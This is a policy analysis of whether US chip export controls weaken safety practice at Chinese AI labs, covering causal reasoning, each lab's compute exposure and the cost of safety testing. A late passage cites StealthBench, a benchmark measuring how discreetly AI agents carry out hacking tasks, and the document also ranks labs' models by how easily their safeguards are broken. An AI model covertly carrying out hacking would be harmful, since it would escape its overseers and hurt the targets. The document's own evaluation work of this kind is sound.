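# Separating the effect of chip export controls from other causes of weak safety practice at Chinese AI labs

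## The claim that chip rules weaken safety, and what it would take to test it

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it supplies certain goods to certain foreign buyers. The United States first applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends them to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. AI developers need this computing power, which they call "compute", to train and test models and to run them for customers.

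Chinese developers also lag on safety practice, meaning the tests, safeguards, published frameworks, governance and disclosure that a developer uses to find and reduce harm from its models. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who spent two weeks among Chinese companies and researchers in July 2026 and came back sympathetic, concedes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that their safeguards against misuse are weaker than the American ones. He cites a review by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, which found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, but that those five did not do so for every release.

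One possible explanation for weak safety practice at Chinese AI labs is that those short of chips use what they have to build and sell models, leaving only the remainder for safety work. If that is right, looser chip rules would improve safety somewhat; otherwise, they would lead to more capable models from labs that are no more careful than before.

### The labs

Seven companies matter most here.

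- DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng started in 2023 as an offshoot of the investment firm High-Flyer, became known worldwide in early 2025 for its cheap and capable R1 model.
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models and has worked with Huawei to run its systems on Chinese chips.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and rents the computing power on which it trains them.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up with chat and video apps as well as models of its own.
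- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models and designs some of its own chips.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.

The start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, while the conglomerates Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. The labs with more chips are therefore mostly the labs with more money, which will make it hard to attribute a difference in safety to either one.

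### The claim, stated exactly

The claim is that Chinese labs would now be doing more safety work if the United States had never restricted chip exports to China and everything the rules did not influence had stayed the same. The opposite claim is that they would be doing about the same amount, because a lack of chips is not what limits their safety work.

The claim concerns the amount and quality of a lab's safety work, even if capability grows faster. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed in 2024 that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". A lab with twice the chips might run more safety tests but also build a far more capable model, and so end up further below that line than it started. The claim also mostly concerns frontier risk, which is severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human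 control. Chinese labs already put real effort into content safety, the prevention of illegal or politically forbidden outputs, because they cannot operate without it.

Most of the published argument is about a separate question, whether the chip rules make the world safer overall. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to keep a large lead over autocracies because it would give them "breathing room" to slow down. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, quotes him and asks how large a lead would ever be enough. In another essay she objected to calling chip controls "AI safety" at all. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that the fewer actors hold the chips, the fewer can build something dangerous. That could be true even if the rules make each Chinese lab more careless. A barely tested model may do less harm than a well-tested one if it is also much weaker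 or arrives a year later.

### Counterfactual, confounder, mediator

Three terms from the study of cause and effect are the most useful for sorting this out. For example, a commuter might arrive forty minutes late on a day when the city has closed a bridge on her route.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the supposed cause. In this example, it is the time she would have arrived if the bridge had been open. Nobody can observe that time, so it can only be estimated, for example from her arrival times on other days or from how a colleague who never uses the bridge fared.

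A confounder is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. If a storm led the city to close a bridge and also slowed traffic everywhere, a driver who arrived forty minutes late would have been late even without the closure, so the closure did not cause the whole delay.

A mediator is a step on the path from cause to effect. If a bridge closure forces a driver to queue for a tunnel, and the queue makes her late, then the closure and the queue both explain her lateness. Anyone who compares her only with other people in the same queue will wrongly conclude that the closure did not delay her.

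Testing the claim requires estimating what a lab's safety practice would be without chip rules. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) makes this kind of estimate for chip production. In 2019 the Dutch government, under US pressure, blocked the sale of an advanced chipmaking machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The article argues that if the sale had gone through, SMIC would probably have bought many more of the machines and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. It also finds that the rules barely held back the quality of Chinese models, at least up to mid-2025. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for safety practice.

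### From the chip rule to the safety team

The claim holds only if a chip rule cuts a lab's compute, the lab's managers respond by giving safety work less than they otherwise would, and the work that suffers needs compute.

Any of these links can fail. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* describes how labs that could not import Nvidia's best chips used them in Malaysia and Indonesia, so for some years the rules did not always cause a shortage. Managers may protect a small safety budget from cuts, or there may be no safety budget to cut. Labs also don't need chips to write and publish a risk framework.

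Chip rules could also weaken safety in two ways that don't involve the compute budget. First, Asia Society, a US organisation that reported on the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found that chip scarcity burdens labs partly by taking up engineering time, because their staff must adapt models to Chinese chips. This leaves less time for safety work, even if the safety tests themselves need little compute. The second way is political. Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western ploy to slow the country down, and defending chip rules in the name of safety can only strengthen that suspicion. Silicon Ranch grants that the rules hamper cooperation somewhat but points out that some outside efforts on safety frameworks succeeded while the rules were in force.

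### The case for

Few people argue outright that chip rules weaken safety. The plainest published statement is second-hand. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society says that several people its staff met at the conference argued that US compute restrictions can undermine safety. They may be right, but the Chinese side also had a grievance, since the goodwill gesture that Asia Society's contacts most often asked of Washington was removal from US trade blacklists.

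Other sources supply premises for this claim without drawing the conclusion. Testing the most capable models takes a lot of compute, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) lists soaring compute costs among the pressures on the researchers who do it. If that happens in the country with the most chips, it should be worse in China, where by one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* the whole AI industry has about as much compute as OpenAI alone. The shortage also affects customers. After demand overwhelmed its servers, Zhipu capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier daily number, according to a separate Asia Society article. A company that turns away customers for lack of chips seems unlikely to set many aside for tests that bring in no revenue, though this is an inference, and no lab has published how it divides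 its compute.

The best support for this claim comes from defenders of the rules. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) answers the objection that scarcity makes Chinese labs more inventive by noting that it also limits how much they can experiment. Qian similarly says that researchers at Chinese labs are less free to try new ideas. Much safety research is also experimental, so if scarce chips slow a lab's capability research by limiting its experiments, there is some reason to expect them to slow its safety research too.

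### The case against

The strongest argument against the claim that chip rules weaken safety is that safety testing costs very little compared with training. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work in-house, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6, which had not yet come out. Testing would therefore cost a thousandth as much as training, or less. People at AI labs told him that the burden would lie mostly in complexity and personnel.

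Alexander was writing about American labs, and the fraction does not carry over directly, because the cost of a test depends on its purpose and hardly at all on the lab's wealth. For a lab that spends, say, $250 million on a model, the same $25 million would be a tenth of the bill. But if the cost is mostly pay, and Qian is right that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of US salaries, the share falls back to a little over one percent. Either way, testing seems to be limited more by people than by chips, so the engineering time lost to Chinese hardware supports the claim better than the compute bill does.

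Chinese labs may also not want to do more safety work. The Asia Society report from Shanghai that relays the claim also says that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of their own. Labenz's explanation for the start-ups is that they see themselves as followers. By the time they reach a given level of capability, American models at that level have been public for a while, and if nothing terrible has happened, they see little reason to worry. He compares them to Meta, which was not short of chips when it released its Llama models.

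Alexander and Labenz were not answering the claim that chip rules weaken safety, so their arguments count against it only indirectly. Whether the claim is true depends largely on what a lab would do with extra chips. If the lab would give even a small fixed share of them to safety, the claim is true, though the effect may be small. The claim is false, however severe the shortage, if the lab would put them all into a bigger training run.

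### Four rival causes

Open-weight release, pressure to ship, regulation, and staff and company culture could also explain weak safety practice at Chinese labs. Chip scarcity may have helped produce some of these, which would make them mediators.

Open-weight release is the most likely of these. A lab that publishes a model's trained parameters lets anyone run and change it outside the lab's app, where the lab cannot watch for misuse or cut a user off. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* gives limited access to chips as one explanation for why Chinese labs do this, because a lab that cannot serve all its customers can let other companies host the model on chips the lab could not buy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) makes a looser connection, that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese labs then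 shared openly. But Meta released Llama openly without any such motive, so scarcity cannot be the only reason labs release models openly.

The start-ups would be under pressure to ship new models even if chips were plentiful, because they need them to attract investors. But chip scarcity can add to that pressure, because a lab that has enough chips for only one big training run a year depends more on releasing that model on time.

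Regulation is the clearest rival to chip controls as an explanation for weak safety practice. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, reviews AI services before the public can use them. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* points out that the content rules are the same for everyone, from a student start-up to Alibaba. Those rules did not result from a shortage of chips. A shortage also doesn't readily explain why Chinese companies that signed the frontier-safety commitments in Seoul never published the risk frameworks they had promised. Labenz's best guess is that both companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job.

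Thin staffing at Chinese labs may partly follow from the chip rules. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and she lists compute shortages, low pay and distance from the frontier among the reasons Chinese labs struggle to recruit researchers now working in the United States. A habit of treating safety as paperwork for the regulator probably doesn't come from the chip rules.

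### Why a correlation is not enough

Chinese labs have few chips and score badly on safety, while American labs have many chips and score better. We would expect to see this whether or not the chip rules weaken safety, because the rules apply to companies by country. Every lab they cover also works under Chinese regulation, hires largely from the Chinese labour market and mostly trails the American leaders. A comparison between the two countries cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effects of these other factors.

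Safety practice also varies among American labs. Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average and that much of the reported gap would disappear without them. In tests of how easily users can break a model's safeguards, those two firms' models are the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are easier, and the Chinese models are easier still. Google does not lack chips, so plentiful compute is evidently not enough to produce the best safeguards, although it could still help.

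Capital is a plausible confounder in comparisons between Chinese labs, because it buys both chips and safety staff. Labenz had the impression that China's big technology companies do more safety work than its start-ups. This fits the claim that chip rules weaken safety, since the big companies also have more chips, but he could not say why they do more. They may have more to lose, a more mature culture or "the luxury of paying for it". Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told a congressional committee in written testimony that Chinese companies lack compute because of export controls, weaker domestic chips and far less capital. Capital may matter less for DeepSeek, whose founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but that chip bans were.

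The logic fits in one line:

observed gap = effect of chips + gap that would remain if the labs had equal chips

A raw comparison of labs shows the total difference in their safety practice, without separating the effect of chip rules from other causes. The usual remedy is to compare labs that are alike in other ways, but this can mislead if one of those ways is a mediator, meaning something the chip rules changed that in turn affects safety. For instance, comparing only labs that release open weights would hide any harm that chip scarcity does by pushing labs towards open release. Ignoring differences in funding would cause the opposite error, attributing the effects of funding to chips. An analyst therefore has to decide which of the rival causes the chip rules helped to create before adjusting for any of them.

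A fair test needs a change in compute that hits some labs harder than others for reasons unrelated to how careful they are, and measurements of safety practice before and after that change. If the claim is right, the harder-hit labs should cut back on safety work that uses many chips, such as large-scale testing, while the quality of their published policies stays about the same. If both decline, something other than compute is probably involved.

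The November 2026 rule comes closer to such a change than anything before it. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips. Researchers would need to know how much compute each lab stood to lose before they could use that difference to test the claim.

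## How much computing power the chip rules took from each lab

Exposure is how much a chip rule reduces a lab's compute. It is harder to measure than the effect of a single, permanent cutoff because the US government has changed the rules at least six times since 2022. Each version left some way of getting good chips, and the labs switched to it.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it understates the usefulness of some chips that are good at running trained models and overstates that of others that are hard to program.

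### Chips built to fit the rules, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the first rule. It restricted AI chips based on how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they pass data to other chips, and it covered Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which did arithmetic about as fast as the original chips but passed data to other chips more slowly. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 count of China's chips, Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year. The first rule therefore inconvenienced labs but did little to reduce the number of chips they could get.

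The rules that BIS issued on 17 October 2023 had a larger effect than the 2022 rules. BIS presented them as reinforcing the earlier limits on China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. They set a much stricter limit on arithmetic speed, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a great deal of memory bandwidth but about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the H200 it sold elsewhere. This made the H20 poor for training models but good for running them. Chinese buyers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025.

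By ChinaTalk's counts, China legally imported about 63,000 H100-equivalents in the two years before any rule, 155,000 in the year between the first two rules, and 245,000 in the eighteen months after the second. Legal imports rose after the rules began because demand for AI chips grew rapidly everywhere. The rules seem to have held China's imports at around 160,000 H100-equivalents a year while buyers in other countries multiplied theirs. Comparing only China's imports before and after October 2022 would miss this effect.

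The December 2024 rules targeted chip production inside China. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The controls took effect on 2 December, with some compliance dates delayed to the end of the month. Labs could still import H20s and rent chips abroad, so the rules probably had little effect on them at first. The later effect is on how many Huawei chips they can buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started making an older generation of this memory, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

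### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20 as well. Legal sales stopped, and smugglers filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that they brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, and sales did not resume. The US rule therefore kept H20s out of China for only about three months, and a study that attributed the whole period to US controls would get the cause wrong for most of it.

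Much the same happened with the H200. In January 2026 Washington agreed to consider applications to sell it to China, on conditions that included proof that American buyers would not face shortages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this a mixed signal, since Congress was also showing more interest in restricting rented computing power. Hindustan Times mentions US approval for nearly 900,000 AI chips, but Beijing in effect blocked H200 imports to push companies towards domestic chips, and many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. In November 2026 Nvidia, after losing its chief executive in a scandal over an alleged Chinese agent, said it was "no longer shipping" H200s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. The rules were looser on paper for most of 2026, but the labs probably gained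 little from this.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent it in another country. BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports to prevent this, but had not done so (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) cited this kind of arrangement as the reason for its new rule, which took effect on 19 November.

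The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic goes:

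989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For a newer chip such as the B200, which is about two and a half times as fast, the limit falls to roughly 300. Both limits are small, since ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, in its model of the rule, counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for training frontier models. Data centres that share workloads count as one (National Law Review, 2026), so a lab can't easily get round the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places.

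The rule still allows some access to computing power. It does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. It also does not cover computing power that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. It requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers there if the exporter reports the shipments.

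The rule's practical effect is hard to date. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so a lab could in principle have kept its existing rentals through the winter. But in early November, before the rule existed, Oracle dropped a deal under which Tencent would reportedly have rented 100,000 chips for five years. According to ChinaTalk, US officials had raised concerns about the deal. Within days of the rule's announcement, bankers were reconsidering loans to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres already had idle capacity. New rentals therefore seem to have stopped when the rule was announced or slightly before, while whether labs lose their existing rentals depends on the licences.

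The size of the loss depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore delay it by five or six months. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not said what it will weigh. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also predicts disputes over the rule's statements on the legality of earlier rentals.

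### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's April count, the most detailed public breakdown of China's supply by source, put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
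| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

By this count, more than half of China's compute came through the two routes that the rules were failing to close.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share somewhat lower. Hindustan Times reports the institute's figures as nearly a quarter of China's AI compute from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of what appears to be the same study, puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented. Before the November rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million, or almost a third, rented.

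Estimates of the rented share vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting could be adding more than 60 percent to the compute China owns, which would make rented compute nearly two-fifths of the total. ChinaTalk's own estimate fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November after it rebuilt its model. But it still estimates that a third of the compute good enough to train the most advanced models is rented, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

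Estimates of how much of China's computing power was smuggled are closer than they look, because they don't all count rented chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's compute when rented chips are left out, compared with a fifth in the Institute for Progress figures. Leaving rented chips out of ChinaTalk's table as well would raise its smuggled share from 16 to 25 percent. Epoch's range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end most of the chips in China would have been smuggled.

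To the extent that these estimates are reliable, the chip rules before November 2026 took much less computing power from Chinese labs than their text implied, and the new rule could take away much of what the labs still had.

### Exposure by lab

National totals don't show which labs have the chips. The table below summarizes what is known about the seven labs. "Likely exposure" is a judgement about the share of a lab's training compute that the November 2026 rule puts at risk.

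| Lab | Nvidia chips in China, imported or smuggled | Chips rented overseas | Huawei and other Chinese chips | Likely exposure | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | No figure | Heavy reliance | Little reported | Very high | VOA |
| Alibaba | Large stockpile | Heavy reliance | Its own T-Head chips, increasingly used for Qwen | High, with a cushion | VOA, Carnegie Endowment, Hindustan Times |
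| ByteDance | Large stockpile | Probably the largest renter in Malaysia | Among the first in line for the best ones | High, unless BIS reads the recommender exclusion broadly | Carnegie Endowment, ChinaTalk, Hindustan Times |
| Tencent | Large stockpile | Lost a reported lease of 100,000 chips | Likely to buy many more in 2027 | Medium | ChinaTalk, Hindustan Times |
| Z.ai | No figure | Some, judging by a delay to its next model | Builds systems with Huawei | Medium | VOA |
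| DeepSeek | No figure | No figure | Trains its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips | Lower | Hindustan Times |
| MiniMax | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unknown | |

The evidence for ByteDance is indirect. Of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, about 94 percent is in three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia. DayOne runs two of them and gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. A short-video company can plausibly claim that much of its computing goes to recommendations, so ByteDance could be one of the hardest-hit labs or one of the least affected, depending on how strictly BIS checks that claim.

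The rule's effect also depends on a company's size. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China", and he expected slower training of its next models. But a company with a stockpile can move its most important work onto chips it already has. Moonshot probably can't do this. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters, according to VOA, that losing all overseas compute could double the time between its major releases.

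The biggest gap in the table is smuggled chips, because nobody has published a count for any of these labs. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs were made using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. A lab that rented its Blackwell chips could lose access to them in February, whereas one with smuggled chips in its own building would keep them.

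The ranking of labs also depends on the rule in question. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were among the large customers for the Nvidia chips sold legally in China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They therefore probably lost the most chips to the H20 restriction of 2025. DeepSeek looks relatively safe from the remote-access rule because it has moved to Huawei chips, but that move makes it more exposed to the memory controls of December 2024. No single list of "constrained" labs would be accurate for every year since 2022.

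### A shortage is not the same as the effect of the rules

Chinese labs are short of compute. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free chips for training, and engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told reporters that the shortage had slowed their research over the past year. The claim depends on how much of this shortage the US rules caused.

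Suppose a lab wants 100,000 chips, could pay for 40,000, and has 30,000. It is 70,000 chips short, but the rules can account for at most 10,000 of those, because the lab couldn't afford the other 60,000 anyway. The effect of the rules is the difference between what the lab has and what it would have without them, so it doesn't depend on how many chips the lab wants or how large American clusters are.

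Money limits the start-ups most. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, lists both tighter access to financing and the export restrictions as reasons why Chinese developers work differently. By contrast, the conglomerates ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly equalled all the compute that China rents. Money probably wasn't what stopped the two companies, though they may have asked for more chips than they expected to get.

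The rules and a lack of money also make each other worse. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a lab gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. Some of what looks like a lack of money is therefore the extra cost of getting round the rules. Renting, which spares a small company the cost of buying chips, was a way round both problems. This is another reason to think the new rule weighs most on start-ups such as Moonshot.

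Beijing's import restrictions are harder to classify. If China's government would have blocked the H20 and H200 anyway to protect its own chipmakers, the US rules did not cause that part of the shortage. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep restricting foreign chips in critical infrastructure whatever Washington does. But the US rules gave Beijing a strong reason to want independence from American suppliers, and it might have pushed less hard if the rules had not existed. Counting the block as a response to the US rules gives a larger estimate of their effect than counting it as a separate policy, and the available evidence doesn't settle which is right.

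Export controls also explain part of the shortage of Huawei chips, even though no rule stops a Chinese lab from buying them. Institute for Progress estimates, cited in David Feith's paper for the Hudson Institute, put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. China's chipmakers would probably trail in any case, but the memory controls and American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking tools hold them back further. A study comparing labs that use Huawei chips with labs that use Nvidia chips would therefore not be comparing labs affected by the controls with unaffected labs.

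The chip rules appear to account for most of the compute shortage at the conglomerates, at least for the most advanced chips, and for a smaller, less certain part of the shortage at the start-ups before November 2026. After that date they account for more of the start-ups' shortage, but how much more depends on licences that BIS has yet to decide.

### What errors in the compute figures do to the results

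None of the seven labs publishes a full count of the chips it owns and rents. Smuggled chips are hard to count. In Epoch AI's model, the share of them that outsiders have detected could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024. Rented chips are almost as hard to count, because a lab can rent through an intermediary and cloud companies don't discuss their customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

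The estimates also change with each piece of news. When US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its central estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. A second method, which works backwards from the compute that China's models would need, gave the same national total of about 2.8 million. But this method relies on a guess that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. According to the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, changing that guess by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000. If the true share were 15 or 25 percent, the total would be off by roughly 900,000, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

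Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller than it is. Suppose that labs with more compute really do more safety work. If someone shuffled the compute figures among the labs at random, the pattern would vanish, and random errors shuffle the figures a little. When the errors have nothing to do with a lab's true compute or its safety work, the standard result is:

estimated effect = true effect × (spread of true compute) ÷ (spread of true compute + spread of errors)

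Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of more than five. If the error in each lab's compute were that large, and the labs' true compute typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.6, a study would find a little under half of the true effect on safety practice. If the labs typically differed by a factor of 2.7, it would find about four-fifths. These fractions depend on the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the labs' true compute and of the errors, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The underestimate tends to be worse when a study compares the same labs before and after a rule, because the change in a lab's compute is often small compared with the errors in measuring it. A finding of no effect would therefore be weak evidence that chip rules don't affect safety.

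If every estimate of a Chinese lab's compute is too low by the same proportion, for example because the conversion for a popular chip is wrong, the comparison between labs hardly changes.

Errors in estimates of a lab's compute are more worrying when they correlate with its safety practice. A secretive lab may hide its chips and also publish no safety tests. An analyst would then record little compute and poor safety practice, which would look like evidence that chip rules weaken safety even if the lab had plenty of chips. This error makes the effect look larger or creates one where none exists. Smuggling makes this a practical concern, because outside counts are most likely to miss the chips that a lab has most reason to hide.

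## How a shortage of chips could weaken safety work inside a lab

A shortage of chips affects safety work only through managers' choices about who gets chips, staff time and money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab whose chips have three competing uses: serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. Gan assumes that customers initially get 45 percent of the compute, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent.

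If a lab loses a fifth of its chips, its managers might cut every use by a fifth, but they could easily cut safety work by more. In Gan's model, the less compute customers have left, the more they value the next unit, so the lab gives up more with each chip it takes from them as the shortage gets worse. Customers also complain when a service slows down, while few people outside the lab notice when a safety test doesn't run.

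A chip shortage could weaken safety work in four ways. It could leave fewer chips for safety tests and experiments, or fewer for the safeguards that run while the lab serves users. It could take up engineers' time, because they have to rewrite software for Huawei chips. Or it could reduce revenue, because the lab has to turn paying customers away. Each would leave different evidence that someone inside the lab could see.

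### Fewer chips for tests and experiments

Suppose a lab wants to know whether its newly trained model could help someone break into a power grid. Staff give it many hacking tasks repeatedly, often adjusting the instructions to bring out abilities that it doesn't show at first. Every attempt uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. When chips are scarce, managers have to prioritize, and they may put the tests last.

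If a chip shortage were weakening safety work, an insider would see safety jobs queued behind training runs, tests repeated fewer times than planned, and experiments run on small models instead of the large one. Something like the last of these has happened in capability research. Lin Junyang, who was technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, recalled that his team tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on one with 7 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Labs everywhere use small models for trial runs, so this doesn't show that export controls were the cause. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in the large model, and a safety team limited to the small one would miss them.

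Such tests seem to need few chips. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how discreetly AI agents carry out hacking tasks, cost $345 for 771 runs on eight models, or about $43 per model. That total includes the cost of the three judge models that scored each run. A lab's full set of tests would cost far more, since it would cover biology and loss of control as well as hacking and would use longer tasks. If it cost 10,000 times as much, the total would be about $430,000 per model.

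The burden on the lab is the share of its compute that the tests take up:

s = F ÷ C

F is the cost of the chips for the tests, which doesn't depend on how rich the lab is, and C is the value of all the lab's compute. The table shows s for a hypothetical lab that trains one major model a year, before and after it loses half its compute.

| Chip cost of tests (F) | Share when C = $250 million | Share when C = $125 million |
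|---|---|---|
| $430,000 | 0.17% | 0.34% |
| $5 million | 2% | 4% |
| $25 million | 10% | 20% |

Halving C doubles s in every row, but s in the first row is still about a third of one percent. The tests would take a tenth of the halved budget only if their chips cost $12.5 million, about 290,000 times the cost of StealthBench for one model.

In practice s would probably grow by a factor of less than two, because F also falls when a lab's models are cheaper to run. In StealthBench, each successful, discreet hack cost $2.05 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.54 with Zhipu's GLM 5.2. A lab with fewer chips will tend to build models that use fewer chips, which cost less to test.

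The strongest counterargument is that testing is concentrated just before a release. If a lab does a whole year's testing in two weeks, 0.34 percent of its yearly compute becomes about 9 percent of its chips during that period. The lab also wants spare capacity for the launch at the same time, so a manager might well cut the tests. Starting them earlier, on unfinished versions of the model, would avoid most of the conflict.

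### Staff time and delay

Scott Alexander estimated that testing adds about 0.1 percent to the cost of training. He started from the entire budgets of two testing organisations, so his estimate covers more than chips. He reported on Astral Codex Ten that people at AI labs put the true figure at about 1 percent, because most of the cost comes from complexity, personnel and delay.

Both figures are based on a training cost in the tens of billions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for the training programmes of 2026's frontier models. Alexander's $25 million for testing would be 5 percent of a $500 million programme. The percentage is therefore very uncertain, but the lab staff's point about what the money buys doesn't depend on it. Chip rules don't directly make testers more expensive to hire.

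The effect of a chip shortage on delays from testing is harder to judge. If three weeks of testing hold up a release, that is about 12 percent of a six-month release cycle but only 6 percent of a yearly one. According to an insider account in VOA, Moonshot could move from the shorter cycle to the longer one if it lost all its overseas compute. A shortage that slows training would therefore make the testing delay a smaller share of the cycle and give testers longer to prepare. The effect could reverse if a lab that is already late feels more pressure to release.

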